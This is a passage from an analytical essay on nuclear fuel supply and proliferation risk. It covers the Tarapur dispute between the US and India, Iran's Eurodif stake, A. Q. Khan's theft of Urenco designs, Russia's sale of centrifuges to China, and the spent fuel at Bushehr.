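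Even then, only part of the fuel arrived promptly. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao reported that April that India had received the shipment for 1979 but not the one for 1980. Indian officials had just been to Washington, where the Americans offered no hope of more fuel under existing US laws and suggested "an amicable termination" of the supply agreement.

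### Had the bargain changed?

The United States based its case on what India had done with earlier help. Senator John Glenn pointed out that the United States had told India in writing, four years before the 1974 test, that American material was not to be used in nuclear explosives. India went ahead with the test anyway, and still refused to rule out another. When one peaceful project has contributed to a bomb, a supplier has good reason to ask for more assurance about the next. The Act also treated India like any other buyer in its position and gave it two years to adjust.

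India based its case on the agreement. Rao argued that both countries had completed the constitutional steps that gave it the force of a treaty, and that a later domestic law could not be applied to it retroactively. *Breach of an agreement*, a newspaper editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, went further than Desai had, arguing that the Act had in effect abrogated the agreement because the United States would keep honouring its promise only if India accepted a condition that neither side had agreed to in 1963.

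India had the better argument on the wording of the 1963 agreement. The United States could suspend supply if India broke the agreement's own safeguards or guarantees, and Christopher testified that India had kept its obligations as far as the US government knew. The agreement did not require inspection of other Indian plants. It made equipment exports subject to American laws and licence requirements, but the article on fuel did not mention these and left the detailed terms to a sales contract.

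Washington's argument is stronger as policy than as contract law. The test had shown that India would interpret a promise of peaceful use more loosely than its suppliers did, and inspectors at Tarapur could not see weapons work elsewhere. But a government that wants to be free to respond to such discoveries has to write that freedom into the agreement at the start. The United States had instead promised 30 years of fuel to attract a buyer, and later found the promise too restrictive.

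### Who controlled the spent fuel?

Rowen put the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel at more than 1,000 kg in 1980 and expected about two tonnes by 1993. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb, that would be enough for about 125 bombs and 250 bombs, respectively. India had reprocessing plants that could extract the plutonium.

India had title to the fuel and said that the Americans had always known it meant to reprocess. The United States relied on the clause requiring a "joint determination", which it had never made. As written, the clause concerned a technical question, whether inspectors could do their job at the reprocessing plant. But either party could block reprocessing by declining to agree, and by 1980 Christopher was describing the clause as a veto. The State Department used it for reasons of policy, fearing that Indian reprocessing would undercut its worldwide effort to discourage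 the use of plutonium as fuel.

The governments also disagreed about what would happen when the agreement expired. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief for the American side written nine years before the expiry, reports that India claimed the right to use the plutonium for any purpose after 1993, including weapons. The brief denies that India would have this right and argues that India had already breached the agreement by repudiating its future obligations. The 1963 text does not state clearly which obligations continue after the agreement expires, a serious omission because plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

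The United States could have taken back the spent fuel in exchange for writing off part of the construction loan, as Rowen proposed. The agreement gave it first option on any plutonium that India did not need for its peaceful programme. Earlier talks about returning the fuel had stalled, partly because shipping casks were scarce and storing foreign waste in the United States was unpopular. Later suppliers elsewhere required the fuel's return from the start, as Russia did at Bushehr in Iran.

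Washington eventually consented, and in March 2010 the two countries agreed terms on which India could reprocess spent fuel of American origin. Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* notes that only Japan and the members of Euratom, the European nuclear community, had previously received such advance consent.

### France, China and Russia

India and the United States resolved the supply dispute during Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's visit to Washington in July 1982 by agreeing that France, which did not then insist on full-scope safeguards, would take over as supplier. By October, members of India's upper house were asking whether France had added conditions of its own, as the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982) records. The two governments amended the 1963 agreement on 30 November, according to the United Nations'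 *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America*.

India got its fuel, but the reactors and spent fuel stayed under inspection. The United States avoided breaking its own law or releasing India from its obligations, but it did not get full-scope safeguards. A second supplier had removed most of the pressure the Act was meant to apply.

That option ended in the early 1990s, when France adopted the full-scope condition and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made it a common rule. The 1963 agreement expired in October 1993. Kanavi (1993), in *Fuel for Controversy*, describes an Indian delegation returning from Washington that month without resolving the deadlock over Tarapur's fuel. India nevertheless kept the station under safeguards through a new agreement with the IAEA.

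China, which was not yet a member of the group, supplied fuel in the mid-1990s. Russia, which was a member, relied on an exception for supplies needed to keep a reactor safe. When the United States expressed reservations about a Russian delivery in 2006, India's Ministry of External Affairs replied that India had asked the United States first and that US law had prevented it from supplying the fuel (*Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs*, 2006).

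The United States was by then changing that law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that the Hyde Act of December 2006 allowed the president to exempt an agreement with India from several requirements of US nuclear export law. India had tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998 and still had not accepted inspection of all its plants when Congress allowed that condition to be waived.

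### What other buyers took from it

American officials made confident but conflicting predictions in 1980 about how other countries would react. The State Department expected a cut-off to persuade buyers that the United States was unreliable, and to strengthen those who wanted a complete fuel cycle of their own. Glenn saw the danger in continuing to supply fuel. After the Senate vote, he said it would be "practically impossible" to convince other nations to accept safeguards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate*.

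There is less evidence of what the buyers thought. Rowen told the U.S. Senate that Japanese and European contacts wanted the United States to be a reliable supplier but saw their own position as different from India's. Some had taken the continued shipments to India as a sign that Washington was not serious about proliferation. This is second-hand testimony from an opponent of the sale, but it suggests that buyers consider a supplier's reasons for cutting someone off, not just how often it does so.

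Argentina blamed American supply policy when it announced in 1983 that it had secretly developed uranium enrichment. The head of its nuclear agency cited the US refusal to supply enriched uranium after the 1978 Act. The refusal concerned Argentina's own supply, not Tarapur's, and the military government had an obvious interest in presenting the project as a response to US policy. Still, Argentina clearly gave a cut-off as its reason for developing its own supply.

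India drew the clearest lesson in its 2007 cooperation agreement with the United States. It secured American support for a fuel reserve to cover the lifetime of its reactors, and the two governments agreed to bring in other supplier countries if deliveries failed. The 1963 agreement had ruled out both a large stock and a second supplier.

### Civil help and weapons across many countries

Tarapur's fuel did not produce the plutonium for India's first bomb, so the case is little evidence of how often civil supply helps a weapons programme. Several researchers have looked for a pattern across countries. They typically treat each country in each year as one observation and test whether a weapons programme is more likely after foreign help, allowing for influences such as wealth and military threats.

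Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) draws on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to obtain a bomb, especially if they faced threats to their security. The link held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a reactor. On this account, much of what a recipient turns to military use is know-how, and counting fuel assemblies does nothing to prevent that.

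Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) covers almost the same years but counts only "sensitive" assistance: helping to design or build a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. States that received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In a 2010 exchange in *International Security*, Kroenig argued that the danger lay in these transfers and not in ordinary civil cooperation, while Fuhrmann defended the broader finding.

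In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined a third kind of help, the technical aid that the IAEA gives its members. They found that states receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is uncomfortable for the agency, which also runs the inspections, but it fits Kroenig's view that the type of help matters.

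Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons between 1954 and 2000. Miller accepts that these programmes add technical capacity, but argues that they also have political effects that discourage proliferation. They attract scrutiny, which makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect, and they give the country more to lose from sanctions. The sanctions argument fits India poorly, because India could tolerate losing Tarapur's fuel.

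Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A count of agreements can include help that was never delivered, and it can give a training scheme the same weight as a reactor. The 1963 Tarapur agreement is the kind of civil agreement Fuhrmann counted, but it was not sensitive assistance in Kroenig's sense. Miller asks a different question, about power programmes, and a country can receive a good deal of nuclear help without ever having one. The outcomes differ too, since civil training might lead a government to start a weapons programme that it never finishes, whereas an enrichment plant could enable it to build a bomb.

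A harder problem is that governments that already want a bomb may seek civil help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 governments out of 100 want one. All 10 sign civil agreements, and so do 40 of the other 90. Five of the 10 then start weapons programmes. A researcher would find programmes in 10 per cent of the countries that received help and in none of the rest, even though the help caused none of them. Controlling for military threats removes part of this bias, but a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

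Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few decisions about how to classify a country or date a programme can shift the statistical results. Mark Bell re-examined the statistical literature in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that most proposed causes of proliferation did little to predict cases outside the data used to estimate them. The evidence against supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants is the most convincing, because such plants make the material that a bomb needs. The statistical case against supplying reactor fuel under inspection is much weaker and depends mostly on what the recipient's engineers learn.

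## Shared enrichment plants with closed technology

India had a contract for Tarapur's fuel but no stake in the plants that made it. A recipient might feel safer if it owned part of an enrichment plant or hosted one. Suppliers have offered both arrangements while trying to keep the enrichment process to themselves. France took on foreign shareholders in the Eurodif plant. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands shared their centrifuge technology through the company Urenco, which later put machines in the United States and France. Russia sold China whole centrifuge plants.

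| Arrangement | Where the plant stands | Who operates it | Who holds the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | France | France | France |
| Urenco's European plants | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands | Urenco | The three countries |
| Urenco's American plant | United States | Urenco | The European manufacturer |
| France's centrifuge plant | France | Areva (now Orano) | The European manufacturer |
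| Russian-supplied plants | China | China | Russia |

A government can seize an enrichment plant on its own soil no matter who owns the shares, and foreign shareholders depend on that government for permission to export the uranium.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif was founded in 1973 and came to have five partners: Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain. The partners were to pay for a plant in France and buy their enriched uranium from it. According to *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* in Arms Control Today, only France had access to the technology, and French law alone governed the plant. The other partners therefore had to make decisions, such as whether to invest in new technology, without the information they needed.

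Iran owned 10 per cent of Eurodif indirectly, through its 40 per cent share of Sofidif, a company that held 25 per cent of Eurodif. A 1977 report for the US government, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, lists these shareholdings. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10 per cent of its output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

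The plant started up in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new government had no interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Eurodif claimed compensation for the lost orders and Sofidif claimed unpaid bills. Iran had lent France money to secure a supply of fuel. A Paris court provisionally froze nine billion francs of what France owed on that loan as security for the companies' claims, according to the law report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, published by vLex.

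In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved an agreement to take the dispute to international arbitration, under which France repaid $330 million of the loan, as MEES, a Middle East energy newsletter, reported in *Financial and Banking News*. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, twelve years after the dispute began. Iran received $1.6 billion in all, including interest, and kept its indirect share.

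By then Iran, already under Western sanctions, wanted nuclear power again, and it asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France answered that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Eurodif never supplied Iran with fuel, and Iranian governments have cited the episode ever since as proof that foreign supply is unreliable and that Iran must enrich for itself.

The argument has some force, because Iran was still a shareholder when France refused, and its shares got it nothing. But Iran leaves out that it cancelled the orders itself, and that much of the contract's term passed during a dispute that its own default had started. Iran also told the IAEA in 2003 that it had decided on a centrifuge programme in 1985 and had received drawings around 1987. Both dates are several years before the French refusal, so the refusal may have hardened Iran's policy but cannot have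 started it.

Eurodif kept its process closed. Its plant used gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, while Iran's own programme used centrifuges based on Urenco designs that came through Pakistan.

### Khan and the Urenco designs

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo of March 1970 to develop the centrifuge together. A Urenco brochure held by the Laka Foundation describes how the partnership drew on experience from British, Dutch and German pilot plants. Pooling saved each country from repeating the others' work, but it also meant that poor security in any one country could expose the secrets of all three.

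In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm. FDO's parent company was an important contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, according to an extract from David Albright's book published by Simon & Schuster. *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), which summarises a British government file, describes his work there. Khan was cleared only for "restricted" papers, but through a misunderstanding FDO set him to work on secret ones. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco was going to produce at Almelo. He took documents home, where his wife helped with the translation, and staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. It later emerged that he had asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings.

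Under the treaty, all three governments should have approved a foreigner's access to this material, but a Dutch security officer did not tell the joint commission about Khan, and later had to retire over it. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could see centrifuge designs, but the clearance system had not been set up to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

The file contains no evidence that Khan was collecting information for Pakistan between 1972 and 1974. The post's author suggests that India's nuclear test in May 1974 may have changed his mind. FDO took him off centrifuge work in 1975 and he returned to Pakistan that year, but he kept asking Urenco's staff and contractors for information. Meanwhile, Pakistan bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges. The seriousness of this became clear only in 1979.

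The Dutch government said publicly that it had a "serious suspicion" that Khan had stolen blueprints, which the discovery of old Urenco designs in Libya strengthened, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. A secret Dutch report went further and concluded that Khan had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, probably including an advanced model called the 4M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005). Khan denied at the time that he had passed on the documents he took home.

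It is also unclear why nobody stopped Khan. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years before telling London, and the prime minister replied that a confidential Dutch report had examined how well officials understood what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). In Dawn's *'Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request'* (2005), Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975, says that the Netherlands knew of the suspicions that year and let Khan go because the CIA asked it to. This is one politician's recollection, and the security failures in the British file happened whether or not it is right.

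Pakistan used the stolen centrifuge technology for its own enrichment and later helped Iran, whose programme stayed largely secret until 2002, as the National Security Archive recounts in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Iran thus obtained, through theft and resale, technology that its share in Eurodif had never entitled it to see. Sealing the machines at a customer's plant would not have prevented the leak, because it came from drawings and staff at a supplier's contractor.

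### Machines without the drawings

A centrifuge spins a thin tube, or rotor, at very high speed in a vacuum. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004) describes a Soviet design in which the rotor stands on a needle-like bearing, a magnetic bearing holds the top, and fixed scoops draw off the separated gas. At certain speeds a long rotor bends and vibrates, which can destroy it. Engineers can keep the rotor short enough to stay below the first of these speeds (a *subcritical* machine), or build a longer one with dampers that let it pass through them (a *supercritical* machine).

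A sealed casing hides the rotor's exact shape, the materials that survive the stress, and the manufacturing methods that make thousands of rotors balance. But a competent team can work much of this out. Before Urenco existed, the US government paid a contractor to find out how hard this would be. According to an account quoted by the National Security Archive, no more than 15 people mastered the technical difficulties within 15 months, learned to make every component, and ran a group of linked machines. They had American industry behind them, so a poorer country would need longer. Still, the result suggests that sealing delays a capable recipient by years but may not stop it.

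Urenco's American plant is the simplest example of this arrangement. A 1992 agreement between the United States and the three Urenco governments set the conditions for bringing the technology into the country (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Urenco owns the whole plant, which is in Eunice, New Mexico, and its centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which also supplies Urenco in Europe, according to the US nuclear regulator's page *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*. Three American power companies held stakes at first but dropped out once the plant had its licence. The United States now gets enriched uranium from a foreign-owned plant on its own soil. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 130,000 separative work units (SWU, the industry's measure of enrichment) a year. Eunice had a capacity of 4.9 million SWU a year in 2023, and Urenco is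 adding another 0.7 million (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans*, 2026).

France's position is odder, because a French company bought half of the firm that makes the machines and still did not get the designs. Areva, which ran Eurodif, wanted to replace the old diffusion plant and became Urenco's equal partner in ETC. The terms are in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cardiff Agreement* (2005):

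- Shareholders in ETC may not see classified information by virtue of their shares.
- Areva and Urenco may have as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and they remain competitors in selling enrichment.
- France must keep any plant that uses the technology under IAEA safeguards and may not let it make weapons-grade uranium for weapons.
- The technology may leave the four countries only if all four governments agree.
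- If one country loses classified information, or suspects that it has, it must promptly tell the others.

The recipient's right to more machines makes this a better deal than Eurodif was for Iran. France operates the plant on its own territory without having to ask anyone for each delivery of uranium. The new plant opened in December 2010 and the old one stopped operating in June 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *EU funding for French enrichment plant expansion*.

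The American and French plants are weak tests of whether the technology can be kept closed, though, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and decades of enrichment experience. A stolen centrifuge design would have saved them money but given them no new power over anybody. China also had nuclear weapons when it bought Russian centrifuges, but it badly wanted a centrifuge industry of its own.

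### Russian centrifuges in China

Russia's nuclear ministry, Minatom, was desperate for money after the Soviet collapse. It agreed in December 1992 to build a centrifuge plant in China, and the two countries later extended the deal to four phases at Hanzhong and Lanzhou, with a total capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year. The first phase started work in 1997 and the last went into normal operation in 2013. The first plant was part of a package in which China also bought Russian reactors, and its price in 1995 was about $150 million.

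Russia tried to limit what China would learn. According to Bukharin, the two sides signed an agreement to protect confidential information, equipment and designs, and Russia shrouded some sensitive equipment, though not the centrifuges themselves. Russia also sold old centrifuge models. The minister, Victor Mikhailov, called the technology 15 years old and expected Russia's own plants to move to machines with 1.5 to 2 times the capacity. A later minister, Yevgeny Adamov, said China was not getting Russia's best. Nuclear Engineering International described the contract as a turnkey deal with no transfer of technology.

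Some transfer was unavoidable. Minatom set up a pilot group of centrifuges in 1994 to train Chinese workers. Zhang (2015), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, reports that China built and runs the plants, with Russia supplying the machines and technical help, which is hard to reconcile with calling the plants "turnkey". A Russian participant told Bukharin, "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good."

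China produced its first domestic centrifuge in 2002, five years after the Russian machines started running. It began building a demonstration plant in 2007 and had it working in 2010. Zhang's *China started operation of two new enrichment plants in 2023* estimates that total Chinese capacity had reached about 11 million SWU a year by the end of 2023. The Russian-supplied plants account for about a seventh of that.

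The accounts cited here do not settle whether China copied the Russian centrifuge, because none of them compares the two countries' rotors. Zhang's 2015 paper calls the Chinese technology "likely based on the Russian technology" and says that China's state nuclear company, CNNC, began "localization" of what it had imported while designing its own centrifuges. Much of this history comes from conversations with CNNC experts. CNNC says that its newer centrifuges are its own work and intellectual property (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *China adds new enrichment facility at the Hanzhong plant*, 2018).

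China could also have learned about centrifuges from other sources. It had worked on them since 1958, and Jeffrey Lewis (2013), in *China's New Centrifuge Plants*, notes that it built a supercritical machine in 1981 from material published abroad. Khan claimed to have put up a centrifuge plant near Hanzhong in the early 1980s, though both Lewis and Zhang are unsure how much that contributed. In 2000, Russia's security service arrested a Chinese citizen who was buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in the Urals. The arrest shows that someone was trying to get around the seal, but not who sent the buyer or whether others succeeded.

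Because of its earlier work, China did not start from nothing, but the pilot plant it built in the 1980s did not work well, which is why it went to Russia. A decade after the Russian machines arrived, it was building industrial plants. Copying would explain that, but so would the experience of running a good plant every day, or the larger budgets that followed China's decision in 2004 to expand nuclear power.

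Estimates of how well the Chinese machines perform do not help much either, because analysts derive them from the size of buildings in satellite photographs. Lewis put the Chinese plants at 13 to 14 SWU per square metre, well below the 20 of the early Russian plants, while Zhang put them at about 28. For one plant at Lanzhou, both used a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, but Lewis measured about twice as much floor space as Zhang. For one at Hanzhong, they agreed on the floor space, but Lewis estimated the capacity at 250,000 SWU a year and Zhang at 1.2 million.

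On balance, partial conversion seems likely to me only in the weak sense that the Russian plants taught China something useful.

 Anything stronger would need a description of a Chinese rotor, since China's early experimental machine was supercritical and the Russian ones were subcritical.

Russia's loss from selling enrichment plants to China was commercial, because China already had nuclear weapons. Bukharin warned in 2004 that the sale could hurt Russia's position in the world market, and China's state nuclear company, CNNC, has since said it plans to sell enrichment abroad. For the last phase, which China began building in 2009, Russia supplied much newer machines than before. China had started its own demonstration plant in 2007, so Russia may have had to offer better machines to make the sale.

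### If the host keeps the plant

Sealing a centrifuge protects its design, but a government that seized the plant could run it without the design, because the staff already know how to feed in the gas, watch the flows and replace failed units. Suppose a country without nuclear weapons seized a plant with a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, the size of Russia's first plant in China. Zhang estimates that China's old Lanzhou plant used 1.1 million SWU to make about 6 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, or roughly 180 SWU per kilogram. At that rate, the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb would take about 5,000 SWU. The seized plant could make enough for about a hundred bombs a year, even starting from natural uranium.

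To enrich uranium to 90 per cent, the new owner would first have to rearrange the connections between the machines, since a plant built for reactor fuel does not reach that level in one pass. Bukharin reports that this may be especially easy in Russian-designed plants, where it can be done by turning valves. Inspectors would probably notice the change, but that would not stop the owner from making it.

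The supplier could refuse to send replacements, but this would take a long time to have an effect. Russia designed its sixth-generation centrifuges to last 15 years and expected them to run for 30. That durability makes a sealed plant attractive to an honest recipient, which could keep making fuel for years after a cut-off. A supplier that worries about seizure has to put the plant outside the recipient's country, which leaves the recipient in the same position as Iran with Eurodif.

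### A shared plant for Iran

In January 1995 Minatom, Russia's atomic energy ministry, recorded its intention to negotiate the sale of an enrichment plant to Iran, but the Russian government dropped the idea under American pressure. A decade later Russia instead proposed a joint venture that would enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, while Iran kept some other stages of fuel production at home. Iran gave mixed signals, and Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's experience with Eurodif might explain its reluctance.

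The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when the United States offered Iran a place in a regional enrichment consortium. According to press accounts, Iran could keep enriching to a low level while the partners built a shared plant, but would then have to stop. Washington wanted the plant outside Iran. Iranian officials were willing to discuss a consortium, but only in addition to enrichment on Iranian soil, and Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American terms in early June. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later.

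Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's choice of site. A plant abroad would leave Iran dependent on a host government that might come under American pressure, and Iran's earlier shareholding in France had not helped it. A plant in Iran would contain centrifuges that Iran could seize. Sealing them would help less than in most countries, because Iran can already build its own. Sealing would protect any better designs that the partners brought in, but the United States worries about how much uranium Iran could enrich, and how quickly.

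A consortium would also not settle what happens to the uranium Iran has already enriched. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have been unable to verify how much survived or where it is. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further air strikes on nuclear sites.

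Proposals to deal with the stockpile continued during the war. In May Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel, signalled that it would take the uranium if Iran and the United States reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran's uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Others have often suggested sending it to Russia. In June US Vice President JD Vance described a different plan. He said that under a memorandum of understanding, the United States and the IAEA would help Iran destroy its highly enriched uranium and inspectors would return, Kasyanov (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. But the two governments disagreed about whether inspectors could verify Iran's compliance, as Furlong describes in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*. Former officials told Furlong that everything would depend on how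 much access the inspectors got.

On 9 November an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman ruled out sending the uranium abroad, according to Press TV's *Transfer of highly enriched uranium not on Iran's agenda* (2026). Two days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" and had told Moscow so. Rezaei said that Iran wanted the material as fuel for nuclear ships and submarines it was designing, according to Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profil*. This explanation will not reassure Washington, because standard IAEA safeguards agreements let a state take material out of inspection for use in naval reactors once it has made arrangements with the agency.

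Whatever its views on submarines, Iran also has a bargaining reason to keep the stockpile. In December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under that year's nuclear agreement, and in May 2018 the United States left the agreement. The United States could restore its sanctions by decree, but Iran could not expect to get its uranium back. As in Fearon's model, handing over the stockpile would leave Iran weaker in the next negotiation. The United States also has reason to fear that Iran could accept sanctions relief and keep the means to make ten bombs.

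Diluting the uranium inside Iran would partly address both concerns. Iran would keep the material as reactor fuel without having to trust a foreign custodian. Undoing the dilution would take it months of work in a functioning enrichment plant. But inspectors would first have to find and measure the uranium. In mid-November the war was still unsettled, and Rezaei denied that any talks with Washington were taking place. Iran and the United States had not agreed on a shared enrichment plant or on what would happen to the stockpile.

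## Leased fuel that goes back: the Bushehr reactor in Iran

Iran's only working nuclear power station, at Bushehr on the Persian Gulf, has a capacity of 1,000 megawatts and runs on uranium fuel imported from Russia. The supply agreement obliges Iran to send the spent fuel back. This is usually called leasing, although Iran pays for the fuel. The arrangement is meant to suit both sides, since Iran gets electricity without needing an enrichment plant and the plutonium in the spent fuel leaves the country. So far, however, the plutonium is still at Bushehr.

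### What Russia and Iran agreed

A West German company began building the Bushehr reactor in 1975 and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution. Russia agreed in 1995 to finish it. The United States objected that the project would give Iran expertise and equipment it could use for weapons. In 2002, US officials said they would stop objecting in public if Russia reduced the risk, for instance by requiring Iran to return the spent fuel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*. Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement* notes that Russia had already promised Washington it would take the fuel back, but it had no signed agreement with Iran to do so. The two countries signed one in February 2005, along with a contract for Russia to supply fuel for ten years.

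Russia enriches the uranium and makes it into fuel assemblies, bundles of metal rods filled with uranium pellets. According to NTI, an American nuclear security group, the IAEA checks and seals the assemblies when they reach Bushehr, and the seals stay on until the operators load the reactor. A Russian spokesman said in 2005 that deliveries would start only when the plant was ready (DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal*), so Iran could not build up a stock years ahead.

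Spent fuel assemblies are at first too hot and radioactive to transport, so they go into a pool of water at the plant. A Russian expert told the Arms Control Association that they needed two years there, but other Russian officials told the Americans that the figure was three to five. The assemblies were then to go to a storage site at Zheleznogorsk, in Siberia.

### How much plutonium is at stake

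A reactor like Bushehr's produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Henry Sokolski, who heads the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, assumes that it makes an average of 0.25 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A year at full power would then yield

3,000 × 365 × 0.25 g ≈ 274 kg.

At the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per weapon, that is enough for 34 weapons, or one every eleven days.

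Bushehr has run well below full power on average. In April 2026 Sokolski estimated that it had produced about 2,100 kg of plutonium since 2011, or roughly 140 kg a year. The total would be enough for about 260 weapons by the IAEA's measure, compared with about ten from Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

Returning the fuel on time would shrink this stock but not remove it. If every assembly left after three years of cooling, the pool would still hold about 420 kg of plutonium at any time, enough for some 50 weapons. With five years of cooling, it would hold enough for nearly 90 weapons.

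This plutonium is poor material for a bomb. Fuel in a power reactor stays in the core for several years, during which some of the useful plutonium-239 turns into plutonium-240. That isotope gives off stray neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early and make the explosion much weaker. The mixture is also hotter and more radioactive, so it is harder to handle. But American scientists proved decades ago that plutonium from a civilian power reactor can make a workable weapon, as RealClearWorld's *The Dilemma of Bushehr* (2010) notes. According to Sokolski, the first fuel unloaded at Bushehr is more suitable for a weapon than the rest because it came out early and so has a higher share of plutonium-239.

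Iran would also have to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Sokolski estimates that it makes up about 1 per cent of the fuel, so one weapon would take about 800 kg of fuel, or roughly two assemblies. Iran has no known reprocessing plant, though it did small-scale separation experiments in the 1990s. Sokolski cites a 1977 US government study of a simple plant, no bigger than a small warehouse, that would take six months to build and could separate a bomb's worth of plutonium after ten days of operation. But the study only covered a design, and cutting up intensely radioactive assemblies behind heavy shielding is much harder than experimenting on small samples.

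Other writers think the danger is small. The Moscow Times' opinion article *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War* (2026) calls military use of the fuel "highly unlikely". Exchange Monitor's *Iran nuclear plant debate revives calls for tighter spent fuel safeguards* reports that the Iranian scholar Sasan Karimi has argued that the risk is overstated. They are probably right as long as Iran has highly enriched uranium and can enrich it further, because that is a shorter route to a bomb. If a future agreement removed both the uranium and the means to enrich it, the spent fuel pool at Bushehr would be the largest source of bomb material left in the country.

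### Late deliveries in 2006 and 2007

The 2005 plan was to start the reactor in late 2006. Kerr reported in *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* that Russia and Iran agreed to a new schedule in September 2006, under which the fuel would arrive by March 2007 and the reactor would start six months later. The fuel had not arrived by the end of March.

Russia's contractor blamed Iran, saying it had fallen behind on its monthly payments, which Iran denied. The New York Times then reported that Russia had privately told Iran it would get no fuel until it suspended enrichment, which the UN Security Council was demanding. Russia denied the report.

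Some earlier and later evidence supports the second account. A senior US official said in 2005 that Russia had "made it clear" it would not complete the reactor until Iran had met its international obligations. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that diplomats were still saying Moscow used the delays to put pressure on Tehran. But American officials wanted Russia to apply pressure, so they had reason to say it was doing so. The two accounts are also compatible, since a supplier that is delaying for political reasons can cite an unpaid bill as its excuse.

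If there was an ultimatum, Russia dropped it. Iran kept enriching uranium, and Russia delivered the first fuel in December 2007. By the end of January Iran had received 82 tons, enough for the first loading.

Iran lost hardly any electricity because of the delay, since the plant was not ready either. Iran did not finish loading the fuel until late 2010, and a pump problem then delayed the start again, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*. The station joined the grid in 2011. Iran did lose some confidence in its supplier in 2007, because it had waited nine months without knowing whether paying the bill would be enough to get the fuel.

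### The spent fuel has stayed in Iran

In March 2026 Alexey Likhachev, the head of Russia's state nuclear company Rosatom, said that Bushehr held 210 tons of spent fuel, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. The Moscow Times article estimates that such a reactor would have discharged about this much since 2011. Sokolski says that Russia never took any back. Some of the fuel must have been cooling for more than ten years, twice the longest period that Russian officials mentioned in 2005.

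Sokolski told Alhurra's *Beyond Natanz* that the used fuel has stayed in Iran because returning it is expensive and the assemblies are heavy and hard to handle. Russia and Iran had quarrelled over the cost from the beginning. Iran held up the agreement for about two years because it wanted to be paid for the used fuel, and the environmental group Bellona remarked that Russia would have to buy back its own fuel. When the deal was signed, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran would pay for the return, in about ten years' time.

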